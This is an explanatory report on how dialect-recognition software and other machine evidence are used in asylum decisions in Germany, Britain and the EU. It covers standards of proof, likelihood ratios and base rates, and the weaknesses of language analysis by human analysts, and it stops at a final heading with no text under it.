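# Reliability standards for machine evidence in asylum and migration decisions

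## What is machine evidence, and how can it change an asylum decision?

Asylum is the protection that a state gives to a foreigner who would face persecution at home. The law on it goes back to the 1951 Refugee Convention, which defines a refugee as a person outside their country of nationality who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. For a stateless person, the relevant country is the one where they used to live. EU law adds subsidiary protection for people who fall outside that definition but would face serious harm on return. An official has to decide whether the applicant's account is true and what would happen if the applicant returned, often without documents or anyone else to ask.

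Some authorities now use software for part of this work. Machine evidence is a result that software produces from data about an applicant and that goes into the file to help settle a disputed fact. For instance, software might analyze two minutes of speech and produce a short report giving a 70 percent probability that the dialect is Iraqi Arabic. How such a report can affect a claim depends on when it arrives and how sure the official must be about the disputed fact.

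### From registration to appeal

*Registration of the asylum application* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026) describes the two steps that begin an asylum claim in Germany. A person first makes an asylum request, at the border or inside the country. Officials take photographs and fingerprints, store them in a central register and issue an arrival certificate. The person then goes to a branch of the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) and lodges the formal application. In 2025 the gap between the two steps averaged 11.2 days. BAMF runs its identity software during this period, before the main interview.

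Next the office checks whether another European state is responsible for the case. If so, as UNHCR's *Asylum seeking process* explains to applicants, the person has to go there, and Germany does not examine the substance of the claim. If Germany keeps the case, the applicant has a personal interview, which the law requires according to BAMF's *The stages of the asylum procedure*, and an official then decides. A refused applicant can go to an administrative court.

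The British sequence is similar, starting with a short screening interview that includes questions about what and whom the person fears on return. A longer "substantive" interview follows, and then a grant or a letter with reasons for refusal. Appeals go to the First-tier Tribunal and then, on points of law, to the Upper Tribunal. In the EU, rules that took effect in June 2026 also put a screening stage before many claims, and officials record an indication of nationality at that stage.

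### Why the country matters, and why papers are missing

Officials assess danger in relation to a particular country. A man who fears the Taliban may have a strong claim if he is Afghan, but if he is an Iranian citizen, that fear counts for little because he would have to return to Iran. The *Practical Guide on Nationality* (2025) from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA) therefore treats nationality as a material fact on which officials must collect evidence. Region can matter too, since a war may affect one province and not the next.

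Nationality also determines which procedure a person gets. For applications lodged from 12 June 2026, EU states must use an accelerated procedure if, on average across the Union, 20 percent or fewer of decisions on applicants of the same nationality grant protection. Applicants of these nationalities can also be put into the border procedure, and an appeal then does not automatically stop removal. Unaccompanied children cannot be put into the border procedure on this ground.

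An authentic passport normally settles an applicant's nationality, because it creates a presumption that only concrete contrary evidence can rebut. But many applicants have no passport. The EUAA lists people who never needed one because they never travelled, people whose state refuses documents to their ethnic group, and people from places where the registry offices have collapsed. Others arrive with a forgery. In one of the agency's examples, a genuine national buys a false passport after fellow countrymen tell him he has no chance without one. Officials cannot ask the embassy to confirm nationality either, because they must never contact a state that the applicant says is persecuting them. They must rely on the applicant's own account and whatever other evidence they can find to test it.

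### The kinds of machine evidence

Germany uses speech, face, name and phone tools side by side, as Riemer and colleagues and Manzotti, in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin*, both describe. With document checks and interview summaries, the list runs as follows:

- Speech: dialect recognition software assigns a recording to one of a fixed list of languages or dialects and gives a probability for each (BAMF's program, DIAS, has done this since 2017).
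- Documents: software compares a passport or certificate with genuine specimens and looks for signs of forgery.
- Faces: a matching program compares a photograph with stored images, to find an earlier registration under another name or to check that a document belongs to its bearer.
- Names: transliteration software writes an Arabic name in Latin letters and shows how common the spelling is in the claimed country and elsewhere.
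- Phone data: an extraction program reads a phone and lists signs of origin, such as locations, the countries called most often and the language of messages.
- Interview summaries: a language model condenses the transcript for the official who will decide.

A computer-generated summary counts as machine evidence, even though it doesn't measure anything about the applicant, because an official who reads it instead of the transcript may mistake something the program left out for a gap in the applicant's story.

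BAMF collects the most machine evidence on applicants who have only their own word to show where they come from. It takes fingerprints and a photograph from every applicant, but skips the speech, name and phone checks for those who already have a match in the European visa database.

Language analysis is an older method in which human analysts report on where a speaker probably learned to speak. The United Kingdom hires a contractor to do it, and the British rules on the method are a useful comparison for software.

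### How officials decide what to believe

Credibility assessment means deciding which parts of an applicant's account to accept. Under the Home Office's *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* (2023), British caseworkers consider whether an account is detailed enough, internally consistent, consistent with outside information and plausible in the country concerned. Demeanour does not count. Caseworkers must also allow for age, schooling, trauma and ordinary lapses of memory, and a lie on one point does not discredit everything else. Language analysis and document reports count as outside information, and the better they agree with the account, the more weight the caseworker gives the parts they support.

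Some points will stay uncertain after all this. The benefit of the doubt is the practice of accepting such points without further proof. The British rules attach five conditions to it:

- the applicant has made a genuine effort to substantiate the claim;
- they have handed over what they have and explained what is missing;
- their statements are coherent, plausible and not contrary to available information;
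- they claimed asylum as early as they could, or had good reason not to;
- they are credible in general.

An applicant who meets all five conditions must receive the benefit of the doubt, and a caseworker may still give it to one who meets fewer. The British rule is based on a recommendation in the UN refugee agency's handbook, which the Upper Tribunal described in *KS v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014) as a general guideline and not a rule of law. An adverse machine result can weaken more of an applicant's case than the fact it concerns. If an official treats the result as available information that contradicts the applicant, the third condition fails, and the applicant is no longer entitled to the benefit of the doubt on other points that nobody can document.

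The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before treating a fact as established. Asylum law sets a low standard for the risk of future persecution. In Britain, persecution on return must be reasonably likely, and a one-in-ten chance is enough.

The standard of proof for past and present facts is more complicated. From 2000, British judges followed the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Karanakaran*, which rejected any probability cut-off for individual facts. Officials could give some weight to an event that was less likely than not to have happened, and disregarded only what they had no real doubt was untrue. The Nationality and Borders Act 2022 changed this for claims made on or after 28 June 2022. Section 32 now requires applicants to show, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that they have a characteristic which could cause them to fear persecution,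 or that a persecutor thinks they have it, and that they do fear such persecution. The official assesses future risk only after the applicant has shown this, and still uses the old, lower standard.

The scope of the higher standard was unclear until August 2026, when the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-004745* (2026) held that judges must decide only those two questions on the balance of probabilities. They do not have to test each alleged fact separately against that standard, and must still weigh all the evidence together. Claims under the European Convention on Human Rights, which often rest on the same facts, keep the lower standard throughout.

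Neither of the two questions directly covers which country a person comes from. The Home Office's *Nationality* (2019), British guidance that predates the Act, does. If officials merely doubt the claimed nationality, the applicant must prove it to the lower standard. If officials assert that the person holds some other nationality, they must prove that on the balance of probabilities. So a speech result used only to doubt that a person is Afghan should face a different test from one used to assert that the person is Iranian. The standard also matters because an official who puts the chance that a man is Afghan at 40 percent would reject the claim on the balance of probabilities but could still accept it under the lower standard.

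German courts set a higher standard of proof for the facts. Under section 108 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, judges decide according to their own conviction. The Federal Administrative Court has long required them to be convinced that the applicant's account is true, including the claimed nationality. It also accepts that some doubt may remain, since refugees often have only their own word to offer. The test for future risk is "considerable probability", which asks whether a reasonable person in the applicant's place, weighing everything, would be afraid to go back.

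BAMF's instructions call for a speech test whenever officials cannot establish an applicant's nationality beyond doubt. Manzotti, a legal researcher at the University of Sussex, objects that this holds applicants to more than the balance of probabilities even before the interview. That goes a little far, since a rule for when to run a test does not fix how sure the official must be in the final decision. But the rule does mean that a missing passport is enough to trigger the test, even when nothing in the person's story is suspicious.

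### One applicant, three routes

Farid is an invented asylum applicant whose account is entirely true. He is a 23-year-old Afghan citizen from Herat. His parents took him to Mashhad in Iran when he was three, and he went to school there before moving back at nineteen. He says the Taliban are looking for him because his brother served in the former army. He has no passport. Dialect recognition software gives his speech a score of 71 percent for Persian as spoken in Iran and 24 percent for Dari, the Afghan variety.

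Sometimes officials use a machine result only to prepare interview questions. They then treat it as an indication, not as evidence they rely on in the decision. British practice makes the same distinction for language analysis by human analysts. Under the Home Office's *Language analysis* (2026), officers receive a preliminary report about half an hour after the recording. They may question the claimant about it but must not mention it in the decision. The full report comes some days later, and a refusal may cite it but must never rest on it alone.

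BAMF also classes its speech results as indications, and it must give Farid the chance to respond to the contradiction. He can then explain that he grew up in Mashhad, which may resolve a doubt the official might otherwise never have raised. But the interviewer may now suspect that he is Iranian and ask about Afghan school grades, phone companies and public holidays, and Farid may do poorly because he grew up elsewhere. The EUAA advises interviewers to start from the applicant's own statements and to adapt their questions for people who have lived abroad for a long time. Here, that would mean asking about his parents' papers and how the family lived as Afghans in Iran. If the interviewer does not do this, the refusal can cite his poor knowledge of Afghanistan without mentioning the software, even though the speech result, formally only an indication, led to those questions.

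The result may also change the procedure before anyone decides the claim. EU states must accelerate a claim, subject to certain conditions, if the applicant has intentionally misled them about nationality, and an official who believes the software may conclude that Farid has done so. If the software had pointed to a country under the 20 percent line, the official's belief about his origin could have been enough to accelerate the claim. In an accelerated procedure, he would have less time to get his father's identity papers sent from Herat, and perhaps no automatic right to stay during an appeal. Manzotti expects border screening to work like this once the EUAA has built the shared European speech tool it plans, but the project runs over ten years and the EU's screening regulation does not mention language analysis.

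Finally, the official may cite the result in the refusal. Riemer and colleagues report two German safeguards: speech results can never serve as proof of origin, and they must not be the sole criterion for granting or denying protection. The second still lets an official list the result among several reasons. In Farid's case, the letter might cite the 71 percent and his weak answers about Afghanistan as two independent grounds. This would count the same doubt twice, since he faced those questions because of the 71 percent.

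### Why authorities want these tools, and what worries critics

Germany brought in its software after the arrivals of 2015 and 2016 and the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who posed as a Syrian and obtained subsidiary protection. The government expects the software to allow earlier checks on origin, give decision-makers more information, speed up procedures, reduce fraud and improve security. BAMF received 351,915 applications in 2023. Applications fell to 168,543 by 2025, but BAMF still decided 310,930 cases that year. Human analysis cannot cover that many cases. The UK Home Office, which pays for each test, keeps language analysis for the disputed cases where it expects the most benefit. Honest applicants without papers can also benefit from machine evidence, since a report that supports their account may be their only outside evidence.

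Critics accept that the software is fast but object to the conclusions officials draw from it. Manzotti points out that nationality is a legal status, while speech reflects where a person grew up, and doubts that interviewers can disregard a contradiction once they have seen it. Vallorani (2026), in *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence*, argues that a probability score makes the assessment look more objective than it is.

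The worry about weight is the hardest to answer. BAMF sensibly tells its officials to consider the speech result together with everything else in the file, but they cannot weigh the result properly without knowing how often the software contradicts people who, like Farid, are telling the truth.

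## What does an accuracy figure say about one applicant?

An accuracy figure is the share of test cases that a tool gets right. Even if a tool gets 90 percent right, an official looking at Farid's result can't tell how much it should count, because the figure combines two kinds of error. The tool can contradict a truthful applicant, who may then end up back in danger, or it can confirm a false claim, so that the state may protect someone who doesn't need protection.

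### Two error rates

Call a result a flag if it contradicts the applicant's claim. Two figures then describe the tool:

- The false alarm rate is the share of truthful applicants whom it flags.
- The detection rate is the share of false claims that it flags.

Overall accuracy combines a tool's accuracy on true claims with its accuracy on false ones, weighted by how common each is in the group tested. Suppose 5 percent of the claims in a group are false. A tool that never flags any claim classifies 95 percent of the group's claims correctly but is useless. A tool that flags 90 percent of the false claims and 10 percent of the true ones classifies only 90 percent correctly.

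BAMF has published recognition rates for DIAS, but these are even further from what an official needs. A recognition rate is the share of test recordings that the software assigns to the correct dialect. An overall rate can hide one dialect that the software often mistakes for its neighbour. Even perfect recognition would not bring the false alarm rate down to zero. Farid is Afghan, as he says, but he went to school in Mashhad, so 71 percent for Iranian Persian may be a fair description of how he speaks and is still a false alarm. Testers need recordings of truthful applicants, including some who grew up abroad, to measure the false alarm rate, and recordings of people who claim an origin they do not have to measure the detection rate.

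Both rates also depend on the cut-off. An office that flags any contrary score above 50 percent will catch more false claims than one that flags only those above 90 percent, but it will also contradict more truthful people. A vendor can improve either rate by moving the cut-off, which worsens the other, so a buyer needs both rates measured at the same cut-off.

### From a flag to a probability

The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. It is how many times more likely a flag is if the claim is false than if it is true. For a tool that flags 90 percent of false claims and 10 percent of true ones, the ratio is 9. If the ratio were 1, a flag would be no evidence either way.

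The official wants to know how probable it is that this particular flagged claim is false. For that they also need the base rate, the share of false claims among the people tested. The rule for combining the two, which *The logical structure of expert evidence in court* (2024) sets out for judges, is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds that the claim is false before anyone sees the result, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If 5 percent of claims are false, the prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 19, which is a probability of 9 in 28, or about 32 percent. If 30 percent of claims are false, the odds go from 3 to 7 up to 27 to 7, or about 79 percent. Counting heads in a group of 1,000 applicants gives the same answer:

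| | 5 percent of claims are false | 30 percent of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 50 | 300 |
| False claims that the tool flags | 45 | 270 |
| True claims that the tool flags | 95 | 70 |
| False claims among all flagged | 45 of 140 (32 percent) | 270 of 340 (79 percent) |
| False claims among all not flagged | 5 of 860 (0.6 percent) | 30 of 660 (4.5 percent) |

The last row matters to honest applicants without papers, since a result that agrees with them is real support.

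Readers can easily confuse the share of truthful applicants whom the tool flags with the share of flagged applicants who are truthful. In the group with few false claims, the first share is 10 percent and the second is 68 percent. Lawyers call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy. In medicine, it would mean confusing the share of sick people whom a test detects with the share of positive results that come from sick people.

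*Know your odds*, a blog post from Verified, a Swedish firm that sells language analysis by human experts, applies the arithmetic to automatic dialect tests. It assumes that 80 percent of claims are true and that the test is wrong 20 percent of the time, for true and false claims alike. Half of the claims flagged as false would then be true. A flag is still some evidence, because it raises the probability that a claim is false from 20 to 50 percent, so the post goes too far in calling the result worthless. But an official who thought that four out of five flags were right would be badly mistaken. The same arithmetic applies to the reports of human analysts, including Verified's own.

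Likelihood ratios also matter when a report supports the applicant. Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes (2020), in *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP*, argue that an analyst must always ask how probable the speech would be under a competing explanation. Vowels that fit Syrian Arabic strongly support an applicant's claim to come from Syria only if they would be unusual in speakers from elsewhere.

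Nobody knows the base rate. Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims*, point out that even years later it is hard to tell whether a decision was correct. The state cannot observe what would have happened to someone it protected if they had returned, and it seldom learns what happened to someone it refused. Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025) adds that past decisions vary too much between officials to be treated as correct answers. Refusal rates are no substitute for the base rate, since officials refuse many people whose nationality they accept. An office can, however, repeat the calculation for a range of plausible base rates and see whether its conclusion still holds.

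The base rate also depends on whom the office tests. BAMF tests people because they lack papers, while the Home Office picks disputed cases. If the Home Office's suspicions are better than chance, more of the claims it tests are false, and the same flag is more likely to be correct. But the suspicion is then already part of the prior odds, so the caseworker must not count it again after the result arrives.

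### What the percentage on the report means

The probabilities on a dialect report are calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so that results given as 85 percent are correct 85 percent of the time. Testers can check this by grouping results with similar scores and counting how many in each group were right. Software may pick the right dialect fairly often and still be overconfident, for instance if its 85 percent results are right only 65 percent of the time, and the official can't see this from a single report.

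Software that is well calibrated in a test can also become poorly calibrated when the mix of speakers changes. Suppose the test had equal numbers of speakers of each dialect. Farid's scores of 71 percent for Iranian Persian and 24 percent for Dari then mean that the recording is about three times as probable from a speaker of Iranian Persian as from a speaker of Dari. But if only one in ten applicants who say they are Afghan speaks Iranian Persian, and the rest speak Dari, these scores raise the odds that an applicant speaks Iranian Persian from 1:9 to about 3:9. That is a probability of about 25 percent, although the report gives 71. Speaking Iranian Persian would not by itself establish that the person is an Iranian citizen.

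*NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026), a report on a competition for Arabic speech software, defines spoken dialect identification as estimating which of a closed set of dialects a recording belongs to. Software built this way cannot return "none of these". If the set omits an applicant's dialect, every dialect the software can report is wrong, but the probabilities still add up to 100 percent, and the highest may go to the dialect of a neighbouring country.

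In the alternative, which researchers call open-set recognition, the system can decline to choose. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026), which deals with written text, calls it a false acceptance when the system wrongly assigns an unknown sample to a known category. It argues that in risky uses a system must also measure its confidence, so that a person can step in or take a new sample. For an asylum office, that could mean making a second recording or reporting no speech result.

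Testers can look for this weakness. *Anuvani-LID* (2026), a project on identifying Indian languages, includes recordings in eight foreign languages and in Chhattisgarhi, a relative of Hindi that is not on the software's list. It tests whether the software's top score separates these recordings from those in listed languages. It also adds noise, echo and telephone sound, and cuts some clips to a quarter of a second. An asylum tool needs the same kind of test with unlisted dialects that are close to the listed ones, because an applicant might speak one of them.

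### When real recordings differ from the test

In the same Arabic competition, the organisers' own baseline system identified 81.19 percent of recordings correctly when they resembled its training data, but only 28.70 percent of newly collected speech from 18 city dialects in six countries. The best competitor reached 56.15 percent on the new speech. The teams knew only that the six countries came from a list of 20, and the organisers concede that the task may have been too difficult. An asylum office can make the task easier by tuning software to its own recordings. However, the systems tested were from 2026, and several of the best used recent models built specially for Arabic.

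Some of the loss comes from software learning the wrong thing. Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2023), in *On the Robustness of Arabic Speech Dialect Identification*, trained a model on dialect clips from YouTube and on recordings, largely from television, of Standard Arabic, the formal language of news. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when the model misses speakers of a dialect and when it assigns other people to that dialect. The model scored 89 on material similar to its training data but 5 on television drama series, where retraining on more varied audio raised the best result only to 45. On dialect clips from broadcast news it scored 37, while a version trained without the Standard Arabic recordings scored 80. The first model had probably learned to treat the sound of a television broadcast as a sign of Standard Arabic.

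Something similar could happen in an asylum office. If the Syrian training recordings came through one telephone system and the Iraqi ones through another, the software might learn to tell the telephone systems apart. A test on more recordings from the same two sources would not reveal this.

Testers also need to know the correct answers. The 2023 team collected some of its extra clips by searching YouTube for city names and labelled them by country. A native speaker listened to a sample of the clips where the model disagreed with the label. About three quarters of the labels in the sample were wrong, but the model identified the correct dialect for only about one in nine of the mislabelled clips.

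A change in conditions can alter what a flag means for one applicant. Suppose the earlier tool with a likelihood ratio of 9 is used on real interview recordings, where it still flags 90 percent of false claims but now flags 30 percent of true ones. Its likelihood ratio falls to 3. The probability that a flagged claim is false drops from 32 to 14 percent in the group with few false claims, and from 79 to 56 percent in the other group.

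### Two results with one cause

When several tools flag the same applicant, an official can multiply their likelihood ratios if the results are independent. Two flags with a ratio of 9 each would give a combined ratio of 81, enough to raise a 5 percent prior to 81 percent. Independence here means that among truthful applicants, getting one flag does not change the chance of getting the other, and likewise among applicants with false claims.

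Farid's results would not meet this condition. The childhood in Mashhad that shaped his speech could also explain Iranian numbers among his most frequent phone contacts, messages written in Iranian Persian and poor answers about Afghan schools. Suppose 10 percent of truthful Afghan applicants grew up in Iran, and that the speech test and the phone check both flag these applicants and no other truthful ones. Truthful applicants then get both flags as often as they get one, so the ratio for the pair can't be higher than 9. The probability of a false claim stays at 32 percent or less, although the file seems to contain two separate pieces of evidence.

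Linguists disagree about how much of an applicant's speech a childhood abroad should explain. Yaron Matras reported on a 17-year-old who said he was Syrian but used some Egyptian forms. The boy said he had left Syria at 13, lived in Egypt for two years and later shared a flat with an Egyptian. Matras considered the speech consistent with this account. Hoskin and colleagues reply that nobody could test the explanation without recordings of similar people before and after such contact, and that applicants may adjust their stories to fit an earlier report. Matras worries that comparing two hypotheses leaves out the ways a person's speech can be mixed.

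The boy's explanation is hard to test, but that doesn't make it less likely to be true. If a Syrian with his history is about as likely to use Egyptian forms as an Egyptian posing as a Syrian, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The official should then set his speech aside and look for evidence of the two years in Egypt or the thirteen in Syria.

### Which mistake is worse?

Even a good probability estimate isn't enough to decide what to do. Evans Cameron and colleagues compare the problem to using a weather forecast. Whether a 70 percent chance of rain justifies taking an umbrella depends on how much you mind carrying it and how much you mind getting wet.

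In a simple model from decision theory, let p be the probability that the claim is false, given all the evidence, and suppose that wrongly refusing is k times as bad as wrongly accepting. Accepting then has an expected harm of p, and refusing has an expected harm of k × (1 − p), so refusing is better only if p is greater than k/(k+1). This cut-off is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and about 91 percent if a wrong refusal is ten times as bad.

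By this rule, a flag is too weak for k = 10 even in the group where 30 percent of claims are false, because a flagged claim there is only 79 percent likely to be false. Equivalently, the rule requires posterior odds above k. With k = 10, a flag would need a likelihood ratio above 23 in that group and above 190 in the group where only 5 percent of claims are false. In the second group, a tool that detects 90 percent of false claims would have to flag fewer than one in 200 truthful applicants, and showing that it does would take a large test.

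The rule shows how the numbers interact but is not a legal test. In an interview published by the Australian university UNSW (2019), refugee law scholar Evans Cameron stresses that legal decision-makers shouldn't choose for themselves which mistake they prefer. The law makes that choice through standards and burdens of proof. The rule also leaves out other options, such as asking the applicant another question, where a false alarm may do less harm. A person who lied about their nationality may still face persecution in their real country of origin.

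According to the Toronto student newspaper The Eyeopener, Evans Cameron argues in her book that it is better to grant status to ten people who don't need it than to deny it to one who does. That matches k = 10. In *Could artificial intelligence improve decision-making in refugee cases?*, Evans Cameron (2021) calls wrongly returning a refugee worse "by orders of magnitude". At k = 100, the cut-off would be 99 percent.

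Others worry more about wrongly accepted claims. In *The failures of a 'model' system* (Forced Migration Review), Evans Cameron writes that some Canadian federal judges are most concerned about returning refugees to persecution, and others about giving people a benefit they do not deserve. Hoskin and colleagues stress that the applicant bears the burden of proof, and that false claimants can tailor their stories. They describe a Dutch case in which a woman said that she had lived in Syria for 45 years and spoke only Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. An analyst found non-native features in her Kurmanji. A second expert suggested, as an explanation, that she might have spoken Assyrian as a child, which she had not mentioned in her original statements. If officials accept every such explanation, no speech result could count against anyone.

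Wrong grants also use up housing and money, and may reduce public support for the system. Disagreement about how to weigh the two mistakes matters less when few claims are false. In the group where 5 percent of claims are false, a flagged claim has a 32 percent probability of being false, so even someone who thinks the two mistakes equally bad should not refuse on the flag alone. In the group where 30 percent are false, the decision depends on the size of k.

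Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris think that software could reduce wrong refusals by showing officials how uncertain their judgments are. Their paper is a thought experiment and doesn't test a tool. They argue that many officials are overconfident, and that a prediction with an accurate margin of error could make them less so. Under present law, however, this would hurt applicants. In Canada a claimant must first prove each fact on the balance of probabilities, and the official then decides whether those facts show "more than a mere possibility" of persecution. For example, a woman whose violent former husband can find her must prove that the police will not protect her, and she loses if evidence about the police is scarce. A tool that made the official more doubtful would make her more likely to lose.

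They therefore want the law to change first. An official would compare the claimant's explanation with the most convincing rival one and refuse only if the rival was clearly more persuasive. If the two were equally uncertain, the claimant would win. Farid's speech fits both an Afghan raised in Mashhad and an Iranian, so under this approach his speech alone would not justify refusing him. They also expect political pressure, more claims and some loss of public trust if refusals fell sharply.

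A machine's margin of error has to be checked against known outcomes, and hardly any exist for whole asylum decisions. This is the weak point in the proposal by Evans Cameron and colleagues, who see the lack of data on past outcomes as an opportunity because a machine can quantify its own uncertainty. A dialect tool is easier to check, since researchers can record people whose childhoods they can document.

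## Can speech show where a person comes from?

Human analysts judged origin by ear long before any office had dialect software. Sweden's immigration authority began doing this in 1993, when asylum applications were rising in many European countries, and other governments soon sent it recordings too. Linguists call the method language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO). Wilson (2016), whose University of York thesis *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)* covers the method's history and practice, counted five established agencies and an unknown number of independent experts. Software replaces the listener but still infers origin from speech. Most objections to the human method therefore also apply to machines, and tests of human analysts give some idea of how accurate a machine would have to be to do better.

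### How analysts make a report

In Britain, officers may order a speech analysis only if they have a specific reason to doubt a claimant's origin, such as an accent that does not fit the claimed region or ignorance of landmarks near the claimed home. A senior caseworker has to approve each test, and officers may not test children under 12. The Home Office stopped asking for the claimant's consent in October 2025. It can't force anyone to speak, but it may treat an unexplained refusal as an attempt to conceal information.

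The claimant then talks to an analyst over Microsoft Teams for 20 to 30 minutes. An officer may watch but does not take part, and the analyst gets a reference number instead of a name. Analysts usually ask about the home town, family, work, food and festivals, and avoid the reasons for the asylum claim. At the Dutch immigration service, an official interviews the claimant face to face for about an hour, with an interpreter. Matras (2025) argues in *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)* that the usual questions draw out too many single words, such as the names of dishes and singers. In *Duly verified?*, Matras (2018) suggested asking people to retell a film or describe a time when they were scared, because stories contain more grammar.

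The analyst listens for features that differ between the claimed region and other places. Matras gives examples that separate Syrian from Egyptian Arabic:

| Level | Meaning | Syrian form | Egyptian form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | year | *sine* | *sana* |
| Stress | school | *mádrase* | *madrása* |
| Grammar | not (before a noun or adjective) | *mu* | *miš* |
| Vocabulary | like this | *hēk* | *kida* |
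| Vocabulary | tomato | *banadora* | *tamatim* |

A single form rarely shows where a speaker comes from. People say *miš* in Egypt, but also elsewhere in North Africa and in Palestine. If the speaker also uses a hard g where most other dialects have a j, Palestine is ruled out, and the two features together point to Egypt. An isogloss is the line on a map that marks where one form gives way to another. An analyst looks for the area where all the speaker's forms are used.

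A linguist then sorts the examples under sound, grammar and vocabulary and writes the report. At Sprakab and Verified, two of the largest commercial suppliers, the person who signs the report often does not know the language. The report ends with a grade. The Home Office's current supplier uses five grades, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely" to align with the claimed linguistic community. The middle grade means the supplier can neither confirm nor refute the claim.

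The supplier proposes an alternative community only after finding that the speech does not fit the claimed one. A British report that confirms a claim may therefore lack the comparison with other origins that Hoskin and colleagues call for, in which case it gives an honest applicant weaker support than its grade suggests.

### Who uses it

The Netherlands, Switzerland and Norway run the analysis inside government, with contracted staff who know the languages. Most other governments buy reports from private firms. Australia, New Zealand, Denmark and Germany have used outside agencies. The *LADO Bibliography* from LARG, a research group at the University of Essex, also lists studies of practice in Belgium, Italy and Spain.

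Britain bought its reports mainly from Sprakab until 2014 and then from Verified. Between 2014 and 2017 it paid about £1.2 million for 4,760 reports, or roughly £250 each. The Home Office's guidance has named a new supplier, The Big Word, since April 2025. The British cases in this section all concern the two Swedish firms, so some of the criticism may not apply to The Big Word.

### Does speech show where someone grew up?

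To infer a person's nationality from a recording of their speech, an official has to assume that people speak like the community they grew up in, that this community lives in only one country, and that people who grew up in a country are its citizens. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the other two are true.

Linguists largely accept that speech is linked to upbringing. In the Language and National Origin Group's *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis* (2004), 19 linguists wrote that speech is strongly connected with socialisation, which they defined as learning how to be a member of a local society. Their definition allows for socialisation in more than one place, and many refugees have lived in several.

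One of Matras's cases concerns a young Kurdish man who said he came from a Syrian village two kilometres from the Iraqi border. His family had moved to a refugee camp in Iraq when he was eight, and he later worked there. Sprakab's team placed his speech in northern Iraq and thought a Syrian origin implausible because they heard no clear influence from Arabic. The native speaker on the team came from Armenia, had never visited Syria and knew no Arabic. A second analysis found both Syrian and Iraqi forms in his speech, and several Arabic loanwords, including the words for "animals" and "political party". The tribunal accepted that this fitted his history. Maryns (2004), in *Identifying the asylum speaker*, had already criticised the Belgian authorities over a similar case, in which analysts did not consider a Kurdish speaker's move from Turkey to Iraq.

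Many applicants also grew up with several languages, and an instruction to speak only one of them can lead to a wrong result. A 17-year-old who said he was from Qamishli, in northern Syria, spoke to Verified's interviewer for about five minutes in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language of the region. The interviewer then told him to use his "mother tongue", a phrase that in Kurdish literally means the language of your mother. The boy hesitated and said his mother was from Iraq and had spoken Sorani, another Kurdish language, to him. The interviewer would not advise him, so he continued in Sorani. Verified reported that he could not speak Kurmanji and that his speech was certainly inconsistent with the claimed community. The Home Office refused him on that basis but withdrew the refusal after his side produced a full transcript.

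People adjust their speech to whoever they are talking to, often without noticing. Wilson describes the linguist Chris Corcoran's 2004 analysis of a Dutch interview with a man who said he was from Sierra Leone. The man pronounced some words one way when he brought them up himself and another way after the interpreter had said them. A formal setting has a similar effect. An Arabic speaker who thinks an official interview calls for careful language may say *sana* for "year", the form used in both Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic. An analyst who is only choosing between Syria and Egypt will count it as Egyptian.

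Some applicants may change their speech on purpose, and Matras lists signs of this. An Egyptian who has noticed that Syrians say *mu* for "not" may use it before verbs, where both dialects use *ma*. A speaker may put a Syrian word into an Egyptian expression, producing a phrase that exists in neither dialect. A speaker may also say *tamatim* for "tomato" on arrival and *banadora* a few years later.

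Honest speakers may make the same errors as people imitating a dialect. One man in Matras's 2018 study said he had left Daraa, in southern Syria, at 16. He opened with a typically Syrian greeting, stressed some words the Egyptian way and put *mu* before verbs. Matras thought he might be imitating a Syrian, but also that he might be a nervous Syrian trying to suppress Egyptian forms picked up on the way. In 2025 Matras proposed treating the evidence of imitation as convincing when several of these signs occur together and nothing in the person's reported history explains the foreign forms. The rule is sensible, but an analyst needs a reliable life history to apply it, and the reliability of the applicant's history is often the point in dispute.

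### Does a dialect stop at the border?

Many language varieties cross national borders. The 2004 group mentions ethnic Armenians, who speak the same standard language in Armenia and Azerbaijan, and Hazaras, who speak the same variety of Dari in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In such places analysts can often identify the region but not the country. The group wants them to say in advance which features reliably distinguish speakers from the two countries. If no such features exist, or the recording contains none, analysts should report that they cannot determine the country from language.

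Verified's reports on Syrian Kurds treated *xwarin*, "food", as the Syrian pronunciation and *xarin* as the Iraqi one. They relied on a published study that did not discuss Syria, and whose observations on the point came from one of its two authors, who is from south-eastern Turkey. Matras compared samples from 13 places and found *xarin* in two of the five Iraqi places and four of the eight Syrian ones. These numbers are small, but they are enough to show that the border does not separate the two forms. In one case, Verified's own interviewer, a Kurd from Syria, used both forms in a single sentence.

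Dialects also change within a country. Verified's analysts expected a man from Raqqa to pronounce a certain consonant as g, because a 1997 atlas of Syrian dialects gave that form there. He sometimes used a glottal stop instead, the catch in the middle of "uh-oh", which they took as a sign of Cairo speech. But city people across Syria and its neighbours also use the glottal stop, and young Syrians pick it up. The atlas drew on rural settlements a generation earlier.

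Some borders don't have even an old dialect atlas. In *Linguistic identification in the determination of nationality*, Eades, Fraser and colleagues (2003) examined reports that the Australian government had bought from overseas agencies, many of them on people who said they were Afghan. They pointed out that linguists had hardly studied the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Without such research, an analyst has little to check an impression against.

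### Does growing up in a country make someone a citizen?

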